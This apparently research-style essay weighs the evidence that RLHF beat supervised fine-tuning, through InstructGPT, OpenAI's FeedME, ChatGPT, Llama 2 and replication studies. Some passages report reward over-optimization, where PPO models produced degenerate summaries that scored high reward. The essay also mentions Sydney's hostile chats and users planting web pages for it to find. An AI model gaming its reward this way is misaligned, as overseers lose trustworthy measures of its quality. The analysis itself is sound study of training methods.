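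In one example from the InstructGPT paper, a labeler and InstructGPT were both given a definition of "serendipity" and asked to use the word in a sentence. The labeler wrote a 14-word sentence. InstructGPT wrote 55 words, first repeating the definition and then telling a story about a woman looking for a job in marketing. The labeler's answer is arguably better, since it does only what was asked. But if judges usually like fuller answers, part of InstructGPT's advantage may come from length, as it did with summaries, though the paper doesn't estimate how much.

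On a separate test of offensive language, the SFT model was the least toxic of the researchers' models, but labelers liked it least. The researchers suspected that it was writing "very short or degenerate responses".

Like the summarization paper, the study also lacks a comparison with a supervised model whose demonstrations took labelers as long to produce as the rankings did. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers for each of 26,584 customer prompts, but wrote demonstrations for only 1,430. If they had spent some of the ranking time answering customers' prompts instead, the SFT model would have learned from the right kind of prompt, and probably from longer answers. It might still have lost, but the study provides no way to estimate by how much.

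The researchers also did not test whether the comparisons would have been as useful without reinforcement learning. Their list of open questions includes imitating a selected part of the comparison data, which would have been a simple way to find out. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* also expresses hope for work on "disentangling" the effects of the algorithm from those of the preference data. The 73% win rate is evidence that extra prompts, human rankings and PPO together work better than SFT on a small and rather different set of examples.

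### Other labelers and other prompts

Most of the judges had also supplied the training data, so InstructGPT might have learned the tastes of about 40 particular people. To check this, the researchers hired a second group of labelers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group had. They also divided the original labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for people in the training groups. Guessing would give 50%, so the models kept seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing when tested on new people.

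These checks are good evidence that the models had not just picked up the habits of individual labelers. They are weaker evidence of how the public would judge the answers, because the second group came from the same two firms, although its members had not taken the screening test. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, most came from the United States or from Asian countries such as the Philippines and Bangladesh, and three-quarters were under 35. Labelers also had no contact with the customers, so they had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer had wanted.

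OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelers' instructions, which can shape a model's behaviour in ways that other readers may not like. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed some of the factors involved. The researchers suspect this was partly because they had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. Labelers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models, so the models were not trained on exactly the standard used to evaluate them.

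The test prompts may also have favored InstructGPT. Customers had written them for an early InstructGPT model and so tended to phrase them as instructions, which base GPT-3 handles badly. The researchers repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, many of which were openings for the model to continue, such as the first lines of an essay. The results were broadly the same, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. This makes InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 more convincing, but it adds less to the comparison with SFT, because both kinds of fine-tuned model had trained mainly on instructions.

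No outside group could repeat the experiment exactly. OpenAI had published its comparisons of summaries in 2020, but on the NeurIPS checklist, Ouyang and colleagues answered "No" when asked whether they had supplied the code and data needed to reproduce their main results. OpenAI owned the base models, selected and instructed the labelers, and had a commercial interest in the outcome. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), InstructGPT models were already the default on its paid service in January of that year. None of this suggests the results are wrong, but it makes independent studies with other models and labelers especially important.

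### What the extra training cost

Ouyang and colleagues report the computation used to train the 175B models in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a full day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3's pretraining, its original training on a large collection of text, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. SFT took 4.9 (0.13% of that), and PPO-ptx took 60 (1.6%).

PPO-ptx used about 12 times as much computing as SFT, partly because it also trained on GPT-3's original training text, which roughly doubled the training time. Both runs used little computing compared with pretraining GPT-3.

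The difference in computing probably doesn't explain why InstructGPT beat the SFT model. The researchers had already tried different numbers of passes through the demonstrations before settling on 16, so another hundred would be unlikely to help. To use 12 times as much computing well, the SFT model would have needed many more demonstrations, whose main cost is labelers' time. The researchers did not publish what they paid labelers per hour or in total, so the computing figures leave out the most important cost for a fair comparison.

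They nevertheless argue that RLHF did more to make models helpful than a 100-fold increase in size, so further work on training methods like it was a better investment than larger models, at least for their customers' tasks. This is reasonable advice for a company choosing between fine-tuning a model and pretraining a much bigger one. It is weaker support for RLHF in particular, because the 100-fold figure comes from the comparison with base GPT-3, and SFT accounted for part of that gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that SFT alone helped more than making the model 30 times larger would have. By the figures above, a developer could get that part of the gain with less than a tenth of the computing that PPO-ptx needed.

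### Losses on public benchmarks

Ouyang and colleagues also ran the models on standard academic tests. The table shows the 175B models' scores when the prompt contained no examples. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, SQuADv2 and DROP consist of questions about passages, and the last row is for translation from French to English. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
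|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Ordinary PPO lowered scores the most, by about 21 points on SQuADv2 and 15 on translation. SFT also lowered scores, but by much less on those two tests. PPO-ptx, which added the original training text, recovered most of the loss on both and scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It recovered little of the loss on DROP in this setting, but with a few examples in the prompt it scored 33.3, close to GPT-3's 35.3.

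PPO-ptx did better than SFT on HellaSwag and SQuADv2, slightly worse on DROP and somewhat worse on translation. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to SFT, and on these four tests of other abilities it was not clearly worse than SFT overall, though it would have been if trained with ordinary PPO.

The researchers call such losses an "alignment tax", meaning the ability a model loses when developers train it to do more of what people want. They worried that if the losses were large, developers might not adopt the method, even if labelers liked the results.

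## Did OpenAI and its rivals adopt the method because of the evidence?

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI published its InstructGPT results and announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on its paid service. OpenAI had fine-tuned the models that customers received by a simpler method, without reinforcement learning, so the announcement did not mean, as it appeared to, that the company had adopted RLHF after seeing it win in an experiment. OpenAI took another ten months to release a general-purpose model trained with PPO.

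### The method behind the first default models

OpenAI called RLHF its core technique in its announcement and described the reward model and PPO step by step. It added in a footnote that the models on its service were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method" that it would describe in a later publication.

OpenAI described the method in late 2022, in a short entry in its online index of models for researchers, and called it FeedME. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the full name as "Feedback Made Easy". Labelers rate the overall quality of answers from existing models on a scale that goes up to 7. OpenAI then trains a model to imitate only the answers rated 7 and the demonstrations that people wrote. This is SFT with a larger set of examples,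 and it needs no reward model or PPO.

FeedME still uses human judgements. A labeler can recognize an excellent answer without being able to write one, so the examples may be better than demonstrations alone. But the method discards much of the information in the ratings. It drops answers rated 6 along with answers rated 1, so the model never learns to avoid the bad ones. The model also learns nothing about which of two top-rated answers is better.

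Some researchers count this kind of training as reinforcement learning anyway. Suppose the reward *r* is 1 for an answer rated 7 and 0 for any other answer. The simplest reinforcement learning algorithms then change the model in proportion to

*r*(*y*) · ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)

where ∇ log π(*y* | *x*) is the direction of change that makes answer *y* more probable. Answers with a reward of zero drop out, and for the rest the change is the same as in SFT. If a model wrote its own answers, trained on the best ones and repeated the cycle, it would be doing a crude form of reinforcement learning.

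OpenAI classed FeedME as supervised fine-tuning. Jan Leike, who headed its alignment research, said that the rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, but he did not say how OpenAI had trained them. If some of them were PPO models, the FeedME models partly learned by imitating answers from models trained with RLHF.

OpenAI's instruction-following models reached customers in this order:

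| Available from | Model | Base model | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | SFT on demonstrations |
| January 2022 | text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| March 2022 | text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | FeedME |
| 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | PPO |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | SFT and PPO on conversations |

Human ratings therefore entered OpenAI's main product well before reinforcement learning did. In January 2022 the company already had a PPO model that labelers clearly preferred to its SFT model, yet it released a model trained with FeedME instead. It has not explained the choice or published a comparison of the two methods. FeedME may have worked about as well, or PPO may have been too awkward to run on the company's largest models. Either way, the first general release is evidence that OpenAI found human judgements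 worth using, but not that it thought reinforcement learning was necessary.

### Mistaking FeedME for RLHF

Most readers of the announcement assumed that the default models were trained with RLHF. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) describes a new default tool and credits RLHF with making it safer and more helpful. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* says more vaguely that people "annotated and rated" the model's responses, which fits FeedME as well as RLHF.

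Specialists made the same mistake. In 2022 a writer on a forum popular with AI safety researchers published an essay about text-davinci-002, which often gave nearly the same answer each time it was asked a question with many possible answers. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, and the writer attributed it to RLHF in the essay's title. For months, the writer had told dozens of people that RLHF caused the model's odd behaviour, and none of them had objected. Late in the year, several well-informed people told the writer that OpenAI had not used RLHF for this model, so its behaviour, though accurately described, was not evidence that RLHF causes mode collapse. The writer changed the title and published a correction, which noted that true RLHF models also showed mode collapse.

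The confusion matters because much of what people believed about RLHF in 2022 came from using OpenAI's models. The default model that summer was trained by supervised fine-tuning on selected answers. People who found it much better than GPT-3 and concluded that RLHF worked were therefore judging a different method, as were people who blamed RLHF for the model's faults.

Users also didn't know that OpenAI had changed the base model. It built text-davinci-001 on the original GPT-3, but text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a newer model whose training data included billions of lines of code. The name GPT-3.5 became public only with the model index. Any improvement users noticed in text-davinci-002 over its predecessor might have come from the new base model.

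Forum members later argued about whether OpenAI had misled them. One called this a definitive case of lying and challenged the others to name anyone who had understood the announcement correctly before the index appeared. Another replied that OpenAI had told no explicit lie. In this member's view, some of its researchers had tried to correct an easy misreading, but the company itself had done little.

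It is hard to argue that OpenAI lied, because it disclosed in the footnote that the method was different. But "slightly different" poorly describes RLHF without the reinforcement learning, especially when the main text explains PPO in detail. OpenAI left that description uncorrected for most of a year.

### How much did PPO add?

After OpenAI released text-davinci-003, outsiders could compare a PPO model with a FeedME model from the same family. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* tested the two on classification, summarization and poetry.

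Scale first asked the models to label 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 labeled 91.6% correctly and text-davinci-003 87.2%. The difference of 11 reviews could easily be chance. Without examples, text-davinci-003 scored over 30% higher than text-davinci-002 and about matched the older model's score with examples. The newer model was much better at doing a task from a bare instruction, which is how most people use an assistant.

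The newer model, text-davinci-003, also wrote rhyming poems when asked, which text-davinci-002 mostly failed to do. Scale then had its workers judge 100 explanations of the models' classifications. The workers preferred text-davinci-003's about 75% of the time, even though only text-davinci-002 had an example to follow.

The PPO model's answers were about 65% longer. When Scale asked for a one-sentence summary, text-davinci-003 used 42 words on average and text-davinci-002 used 23. The shortest summary from text-davinci-003 was 32 words. Scale found that the extra text usually contained something important but also made the summaries wordy, and it recommended text-davinci-002 for uses where brevity matters. As with the Reddit summaries, extra length may explain part of the preference for the RLHF model's explanations, but Scale did not estimate how much.

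Scale was not neutral, since it supplied OpenAI with human feedback, as its article mentions, and was using the comparison to advertise its evaluation software. The workers who judged the explanations may also have shared the tastes of the people who supplied the training comparisons. But Scale published the results that favored the older model, and its classification scores do not depend on anyone's taste.

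Ye and colleagues, who had no such connection, ran a much larger test on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task. They found that text-davinci-003 was about equal to text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse on two, sentiment classification and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The second result is unclear, because they also rank text-davinci-003 first on that task when the prompt contained no examples. In one test, the models had to identify a laptop review's opinion of a particular feature. Without examples, text-davinci-002 scored 86% and text-davinci-003 scored 84%, while code-davinci-002, the base model with neither kind of fine-tuning, scored 93%. The researchers tested the base model on only 100 reviews, but its higher score is consistent with the losses on academic tests that OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT.

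Ye and colleagues conclude that RLHF makes answers more like a person's without adding much knowledge. But they tested tasks with definite answers, while customers mostly asked OpenAI's models for open-ended writing. A model could get much better at drafting letters without improving on these tests.

Neither study isolates the effect of PPO. OpenAI warned in its index that it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so even two models trained by the same method might have learned from different data. By November 2022 OpenAI had also had eight more months to collect feedback, and it may have changed the base model. The two studies support only the claim that the model trained with PPO followed bare instructions better and wrote more, with little or no gain in accuracy on standard tasks.

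### The argument over ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out two days after text-davinci-003. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. That month Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 experiments and later the team that trained models to summarize Reddit posts, published a defence of his work, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Some people concerned about AI safety had argued that RLHF did harm by making AI more profitable and so speeding up its development. Christiano answered that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning worked nearly as well and companies could fix obvious problems in other ways.

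His main critic in the comments, whom he calls Oliver, was baffled to read this just after ChatGPT's success. Oliver wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

Christiano replied that the difference between text-davinci-002's supervised tuning and text-davinci-003's RLHF was "modest". In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users and made it easy for anyone to try, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

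Christiano was closer to the facts. Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, OpenAI had also replaced the base model and introduced FeedME, so RLHF was far from the only difference. But this does not establish that supervised training would have done as well. The critic argued that earlier chatbots had failed largely because they said offensive or embarrassing things, and that writing demonstrations to prevent this would have been much harder than using RLHF. Christiano replied that OpenAI had surely collected supervised data as well, and that the main problem with earlier chatbots was their much weaker base models. OpenAI did begin ChatGPT's training with SFT, using conversations in which its trainers wrote both sides.

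In February, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile conversations with users. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it with supervised methods and no RLHF. One critic of Christiano's position saw the episode as a natural experiment and argued that, if Gwern was right, the choice between the two methods determined whether a chatbot was a viable product.

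Another commenter objected that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had used RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users were planting pages for it to find. Its training method is also a guess, so Sydney is weak evidence for either side.

A third commenter suggested that RLHF improves good answers only a little but does more to prevent bad ones. This would reconcile much of the evidence. Average scores on ordinary tasks, like those in the two tests of text-davinci-003, would barely show the benefit, but it would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to let the public talk to its model. The commenter admitted this was a guess, and nobody in the discussion had data to test it.

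Both sides also had a stake in whether Christiano's research had helped to start a commercial race that many of his readers feared. He bore more responsibility for that race if RLHF had made ChatGPT possible than if imitation would have done nearly as well. He later added a note that he still thought RLHF was "great", but that people overestimated its practical effect compared with the training methods companies would otherwise have used.

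### Why the first laboratories chose it

Christiano's post also explains much about why OpenAI pursued RLHF before anyone had shown that it beat SFT. He wanted to develop more ambitious ways for people to supervise AI, such as having models debate each other in front of a human judge. Like RLHF, these methods required training on expensive human judgements. Before 2017, he writes, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical, so he set out to show that it could work.

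Given that purpose, the natural test was whether RLHF worked at all. Whether demonstrations of equal cost would have worked better was secondary, which may be one reason the early papers lack that comparison. OpenAI's public explanations for InstructGPT were also mostly about safety. The company argued that simple automatic measures cannot fully capture what people want. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Axios that following people's intentions would become more important as AI systems became more powerful. Both arguments support using human judgements, whether through PPO or FeedME.

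Evidence did influence what happened next. According to Christiano, the team refined the method in the study of Reddit summaries until it seemed ready for products, and some members then began applying it to OpenAI's own. Ryan Lowe came to lead this work, which produced InstructGPT. A poor result in 2020 might well have ended this work. Christiano had already put RLHF aside once, in 2017, because the results on an older kind of language model did not look promising enough.

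Two other laboratories adopted RLHF before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they cannot have been copying its success. Anthropic described an assistant trained with RLHF in April 2022, and DeepMind followed in September with Sparrow, a research chatbot that learned from people's preferences and from their judgements of whether it had broken particular rules. DeepMind gave a reason similar to OpenAI's, saying that it is hard to specify what makes a conversation successful.

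The InstructGPT paper probably did not persuade either laboratory, because people who had helped develop RLHF were already working at both:

- Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, had been Christiano's manager at OpenAI. He had persuaded Christiano to use real human feedback in the first experiments instead of simulated feedback, and was an author of both the 2017 paper and the one on Reddit summaries.
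- Amanda Askell, one of the authors of the InstructGPT paper, had moved to Anthropic by the time it appeared.
- Geoffrey Irving, who had built up OpenAI's team for fine-tuning language models in 2018, left for DeepMind and became the senior author of the Sparrow paper.

Anthropic's paper came out less than three months after OpenAI announced InstructGPT, which is very little time to hire labelers, collect comparisons and train models from scratch. Anthropic had also already begun its own experiments. A 2021 paper by Askell and others, which Ouyang and colleagues cite as concurrent work on language assistants, tested simple training methods and how their effects changed with model size.

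The critic in the ChatGPT dispute had noticed the same connections and argued that Anthropic should not count as an independent adopter, since many of its employees had come from OpenAI. He asked for examples of RLHF teams that owed nothing to Christiano's influence. Sparrow's team does not quite qualify, because it included Irving, who had worked with Christiano at OpenAI. The early spread of RLHF is therefore better evidence that its developers believed in it than that outsiders read the results and changed their minds. The developers had some basis for their belief, since they had seen the experiments first-hand, including the ones that failed.

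### After ChatGPT

Many outside developers became interested in early 2023, and at first the best-known open projects used SFT alone. In March, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's small base model LLaMA 7B. In an extract on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (*14 items tagged “fine-tuning”*), they report that they trained it on 52,000 demonstrations and that it behaves similarly to text-davinci-003. They emphasize that others could reproduce it for less than $600. Later that month, a group led by Berkeley researchers released Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on about 70,000 user-shared conversations, mostly with ChatGPT.

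Both groups imitated a successful product's answers but not its training. They did not need labelers, because OpenAI's models had already written the responses. The Stanford researchers used text-davinci-003, which had been trained with PPO, to generate the demonstrations for Alpaca's supervised fine-tuning. Any success that Alpaca and Vicuna had is therefore poor evidence that developers could have done without RLHF from the start. It does show that a small team with access to such answers had little immediate reason to pay for comparisons and PPO.

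Larger developers went beyond SFT. OpenAI used RLHF again for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Meta used it for the chat version of Llama 2 in July, citing its own experiments. By the end of the year, several open projects had also followed SFT with training on comparisons, often using DPO instead of PPO. Hugging Face's Zephyr did so in October and Mistral's Mixtral Instruct in December.

All these developers had seen both the published results and ChatGPT's popularity, so the timing cannot separate the two influences. Their choice of method is more informative, because a developer who only wanted to copy OpenAI's recipe would have used PPO. The Zephyr and Mixtral teams still trained on preference comparisons but replaced PPO with a simpler method.

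## Did other teams find the same advantage?

After InstructGPT, open projects that compared RLHF with SFT also found an advantage for RLHF, though on general instructions it was smaller than the 73% win rate OpenAI had reported. The large laboratories that adopted RLHF early provide limited evidence. Anthropic had no model trained on demonstrations to compare with, and Meta's main human evaluation of Llama 2 compared its RLHF models with other developers' models, not with its own SFT model.

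### Anthropic's baseline

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Anthropic's assistant, with up to 52 billion parameters, without an SFT stage like OpenAI's. They started from a "context-distilled" model, which had learned to answer as if every prompt began with sample conversations featuring a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They also used this model as their baseline, and describe context distillation as much more like prompting than like supervised training. Their comparison therefore resembles the one between InstructGPT and GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, which InstructGPT won 71% of the time, and provides little evidence about how RLHF compares with SFT.

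The study is still a useful independent test of whether comparisons and reinforcement learning work with other labelers. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. They made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 while trying to provoke harmful answers. Anthropic let them decide what "helpful" meant and selected them for the quality of their writing, without checking whether their choices matched the researchers'. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's summarization study. Despite this disagreement, crowdworkers found the models trained on both sets of comparisons very helpful and much less harmful.

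Bai and colleagues also hired professional writers to play the assistant in conversations, and crowdworkers preferred the RLHF model's answers to the writers' about 57% of the time. A supervised model that imitated these writers perfectly should therefore lose to the RLHF model by the same margin, which is an indirect argument against relying on demonstrations alone. However, the crowdworkers came from the same project that supplied the training comparisons, and the researchers warn that the result may not carry over to real-world tasks.

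### Llama 2

In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta report 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons, or about 51 comparisons for every demonstration. The team had started with millions of demonstrations from public collections, but got better results from a much smaller number of carefully written ones. They then checked 180 examples by hand and were surprised to find that the SFT model's answers were often as good as those people had written, so they moved most of the labeling effort to comparisons.

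Labelers sent in comparisons every week. The researchers used them to improve two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and trained five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. New comparisons had to use responses from the latest chat model to keep the reward models accurate.

Up to the fourth version, Meta used only rejection sampling. The 70B model generated several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta trained the next model to imitate the chosen answers. Meta also trained the smaller Llama 2 models on the 70B model's answers. After the fourth version, Meta added PPO on top of rejection sampling. Each round of rejection sampling ends with the same kind of training as SFT, though Touvron and colleagues call both it and PPO reinforcement learning.

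The third version of the model was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines, apparently because it had trained only on answers from the version just before it. The researchers then added the best answers from all earlier rounds, which they say fixed the problem.

Meta tracked Llama 2's progress by measuring how often each version beat ChatGPT. Meta's own reward models rated Llama 2 ahead on both helpfulness and safety after the third version, before Meta began using PPO. But Meta had used those reward models to train Llama 2, so the researchers also used GPT-4 to compare the two models. GPT-4 preferred the latest version of Llama 2 more than 60% of the time, a smaller advantage than the reward models had given it.

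Human judges found almost no difference between the 70B model and ChatGPT. On about 4,000 prompts, with three raters each, the 70B model won 36% of the time, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%, which is a win rate of about 53% without the ties. The prompts differed from those in the GPT-4 evaluation, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they are a reason to be careful with the automatic scores, which make up the record of improvement from the SFT model through the RLHF versions.

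In Meta's human evaluation, the closest thing to a test against SFT was a comparison with Vicuna, which was trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Llama 2's 34B chat model beat a 33B Vicuna more than 75% of the time. But the two had different base models and learned from different demonstrations, and either difference could explain much of the gap.

### Do people judge better than they write?

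Many of the Llama 2 researchers at first preferred supervised training because a demonstration gives the model something to learn from at every token, while a comparison gives one judgement about a whole answer. Reinforcement learning also had a reputation for instability. They changed their minds during the project, and their reasons best explain why comparisons might work better than demonstrations in general.

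They argue that even skilled labelers write answers of very uneven quality. An SFT model learns the poor answers along with the good ones, and cannot write better than the best labelers. People disagree less when they compare two answers, so a reward model quickly learns to give the worst answers low scores. People can also recognize good answers they could not have written themselves. The researchers compare this to art, which many people can appreciate and criticize without being artists.

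Meta's main evidence is a chart in which low-scoring answers gradually disappear from one version of the chat model to the next. But the scores come from a reward model, and Meta was training the chat model to raise such scores, so some shift would appear even if people saw no improvement.

The claim that comparisons are more consistent also needs qualifying. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted labelers' choices 63.2% of the time on average. Its accuracy was 80.7% when labelers had marked one answer as significantly better, but only 54.7% when they had marked the difference as negligible or were unsure. The researchers argue that the clear cases matter most for improving the model. That is reasonable early in training, when many answers are plainly bad, but less reassuring as the answers get better and more alike.

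*Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* suggests that language models' ability to write better than labelers comes fundamentally from RLHF. This is the strongest part of its argument, but it fits poorly with the paper's own check of 180 examples, which found that the SFT model's answers were often competitive with the labelers' before RLHF began. Some of the writing ability must have come from the base model, which was trained on far more text than the labelers' demonstrations.

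### Repeating the Reddit summaries

Two open projects repeated OpenAI's summarization study, mainly with Pythia, a family of open base models. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) wrote *trlX*, a software library for RLHF, and tested it by training summarization models of up to 20 billion parameters. Annotators compared each PPO model with an SFT model of the same size. At 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, they preferred the PPO summaries more than 70% of the time. The SFT model scored slightly better on ROUGE, which measures shared words, as it had in OpenAI's study.

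Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, four times each with different random starting conditions. GPT-3.5, used as the judge instead of people, rated the best 6.9B PPO model's summaries above the Reddit users' own nearly 80% of the time. OpenAI's labelers had preferred the summaries from its 6.7B feedback model 70% of the time, but the judges were different, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the newer model was better.

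PPO again made the summaries longer, so Huang and colleagues grouped summaries by their length relative to the reference. PPO beat SFT in every group. Havrilla and colleagues also trained models with ILQL, a reinforcement learning method that uses a fixed set of comparisons, without generating new answers during training. The ILQL summaries were shorter than the SFT model's, but annotators still often preferred them because they covered the key points better, so length cannot explain the whole advantage.

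An example from Huang and colleagues' 1B models illustrates what the reward model scored highly. A Reddit user's mother woke them with a loud television and refused to turn it down. The user retaliated by playing "Gangnam Style" on repeat until the walls vibrated, and the mother shut off the internet. The SFT summary mentions the television and the mother's anger but omits the song and the loss of internet. The PPO summary includes the vibrating walls and the loss of internet but wrongly attributes the noise that shook the walls to the mother.

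A 6.9B reward model scored the SFT summary −4.0 and the PPO summary 1.3. Given that gap, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would choose the PPO summary more than 99% of the time. The PPO summary covers more of the story, but the reward model seems not to have detected a serious mistake in it, or at least to have penalized it only slightly. This is only one example, from the smallest models in the study.

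The two projects show that outsiders could write their own code, use open models and still reproduce the result. Both used the comparisons OpenAI published, however, so they are not fully independent. Both also used the Reddit users' mediocre summaries as demonstrations, so they don't show whether supervised fine-tuning on better demonstrations would have matched reinforcement learning.

### What had to be right

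PPO was harder to get working than SFT. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details that mattered or might matter, some of them easy to miss. For example, programmers often use the same token to mark the end of a text and to fill unused space. Training ignores the filler, so the model never learns to produce the end token, and its summaries run on. The reward model's score is taken at the end token, so a summary without one has no meaningful score. Huang and colleagues used a separate filler token and gave any summary without an end token a fixed score of −1.

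They also turned off dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. PPO compares a token's probability before and after an update to determine how far to change the model. Dropout makes these probabilities vary at random even when the model has learned nothing.

Havrilla and colleagues found that PPO needed large batches of at least 128 examples and a learning rate about ten times lower than their SFT rate. Huang and colleagues got good results with one learning rate for all three stages, but that rate was low, close to the one Havrilla's team used for PPO.

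The most serious failures came from over-optimization. In two of the 1B runs by Huang and colleagues, the model learned to run words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred its summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. By the training objective these runs were successes, since their reward was higher even after the KL penalty. The figures help to explain how this could happen. The KL divergence was about 50 in one run and 85 in the other, and the researchers had set β to 0.05, so the penalty was

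0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points and 0.05 × 85 = 4.25 points

A summary that raised the reward model's score by more than this was worth producing, however strange it looked.

The 1B reward model was probably part of the problem. It agreed with GPT-3.5 about which summary was better only around 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The 2.8B and 6.9B reward models agreed 73% and 77% of the time. Havrilla and colleagues used a reward model of about 6B parameters for every size of summarization model, much as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT. A small model may need a larger reward model to benefit from RLHF.

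Bai and colleagues had tested for over-optimization more systematically. They divided their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half, then used one for reinforcement learning and the other only to check the results. For about the first 150,000 training samples, both models' scores for the answers rose largely together. After that, the model used for training scored the answers increasingly higher than the other did. A developer can use this check to decide when to stop training, but SFT doesn't need a second model to guard against this failure.

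These difficulties affect whether comparisons between PPO and SFT are fair, because a published win for PPO usually comes from a team that worked hard to make it succeed. A developer with limited time might get less out of PPO, and could reasonably prefer SFT even after accepting the published results.

### Several methods on one dataset

The most informative outside test is *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford project for studying these methods cheaply. The team wanted to know how much reinforcement learning had contributed to OpenAI's models, given that text-davinci-002 had worked well without it. They trained LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations and used the resulting SFT model as the starting point for every other method. Sixteen crowdworkers then compared pairs of the SFT model's answers to another 10,000 instructions, at a cost of about $3,000.

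The researchers measured each model's win rate against text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions. For the first column of figures, people supplied both the training comparisons and the final judgements. For the second, language models prompted to imitate crowdworkers supplied both.

| Method | Win rate, people | Win rate, simulated judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| Best-of-1024 | 50.7% | 45.0% |
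| Rejection sampling | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| SFT, 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| SFT, 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| SFT, then imitation of the preferred answers | 37.9% | 36.6% |
| Base model | 6.5% | 11.3% |

With 805 instructions, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so PPO's lead of almost 11 points over its SFT starting point is real, at least for these judges. In the human results, the difference between SFT and rejection sampling could easily be chance. Of the other methods that people judged, best-of-1024 came closest to PPO. It uses the reward model to pick the best of 1,024 SFT answers. DPO equalled PPO with the simulated judges, at 46.8%, but the researchers report no human result for it.

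SFT produced most of the improvement, raising the human win rate by about 38 points over the base model, and PPO added 11 more. InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 had also come mostly from SFT, with a smaller gain from PPO.

AlpacaFarm also addresses one of the InstructGPT study's main weaknesses, the SFT model's lack of customer prompts. AlpacaFarm trained one SFT model on 52,000 demonstrations, which covered every instruction in the dataset, including those used for comparisons and PPO. In human evaluation, this model still did no better than the SFT model trained on 10,000 demonstrations, and clearly worse than the PPO model. On this dataset, adding more demonstrations of the same kind did not produce the improvement that comparisons did.

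But the demonstrations were unusual because text-davinci-003 had written them and was also the opponent in the evaluation. A perfect imitator would beat it about 50% of the time. SFT came fairly close to that limit and PPO exceeded it, which fits Meta's argument that training on comparisons can exceed the limit of imitation. The result doesn't show how SFT would do with demonstrations from a better writer.

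Dubois and colleagues also tested "binary FeedME", which trains a model to imitate only the preferred answer from each pair. It did worse than stopping after SFT. OpenAI's FeedME kept only top-rated answers, but in AlpacaFarm the preferred answer only had to beat one other answer from the same 7B model, and both might have been poor.

### How much did the choice of judge matter?

AlpacaFarm also reports a test in which people judged the PPO model trained on simulated comparisons. The simulated judges had given that model a win rate of 46.8%, ten points higher than the SFT model's. People gave it 43%, slightly less than the 44% they gave the SFT model.

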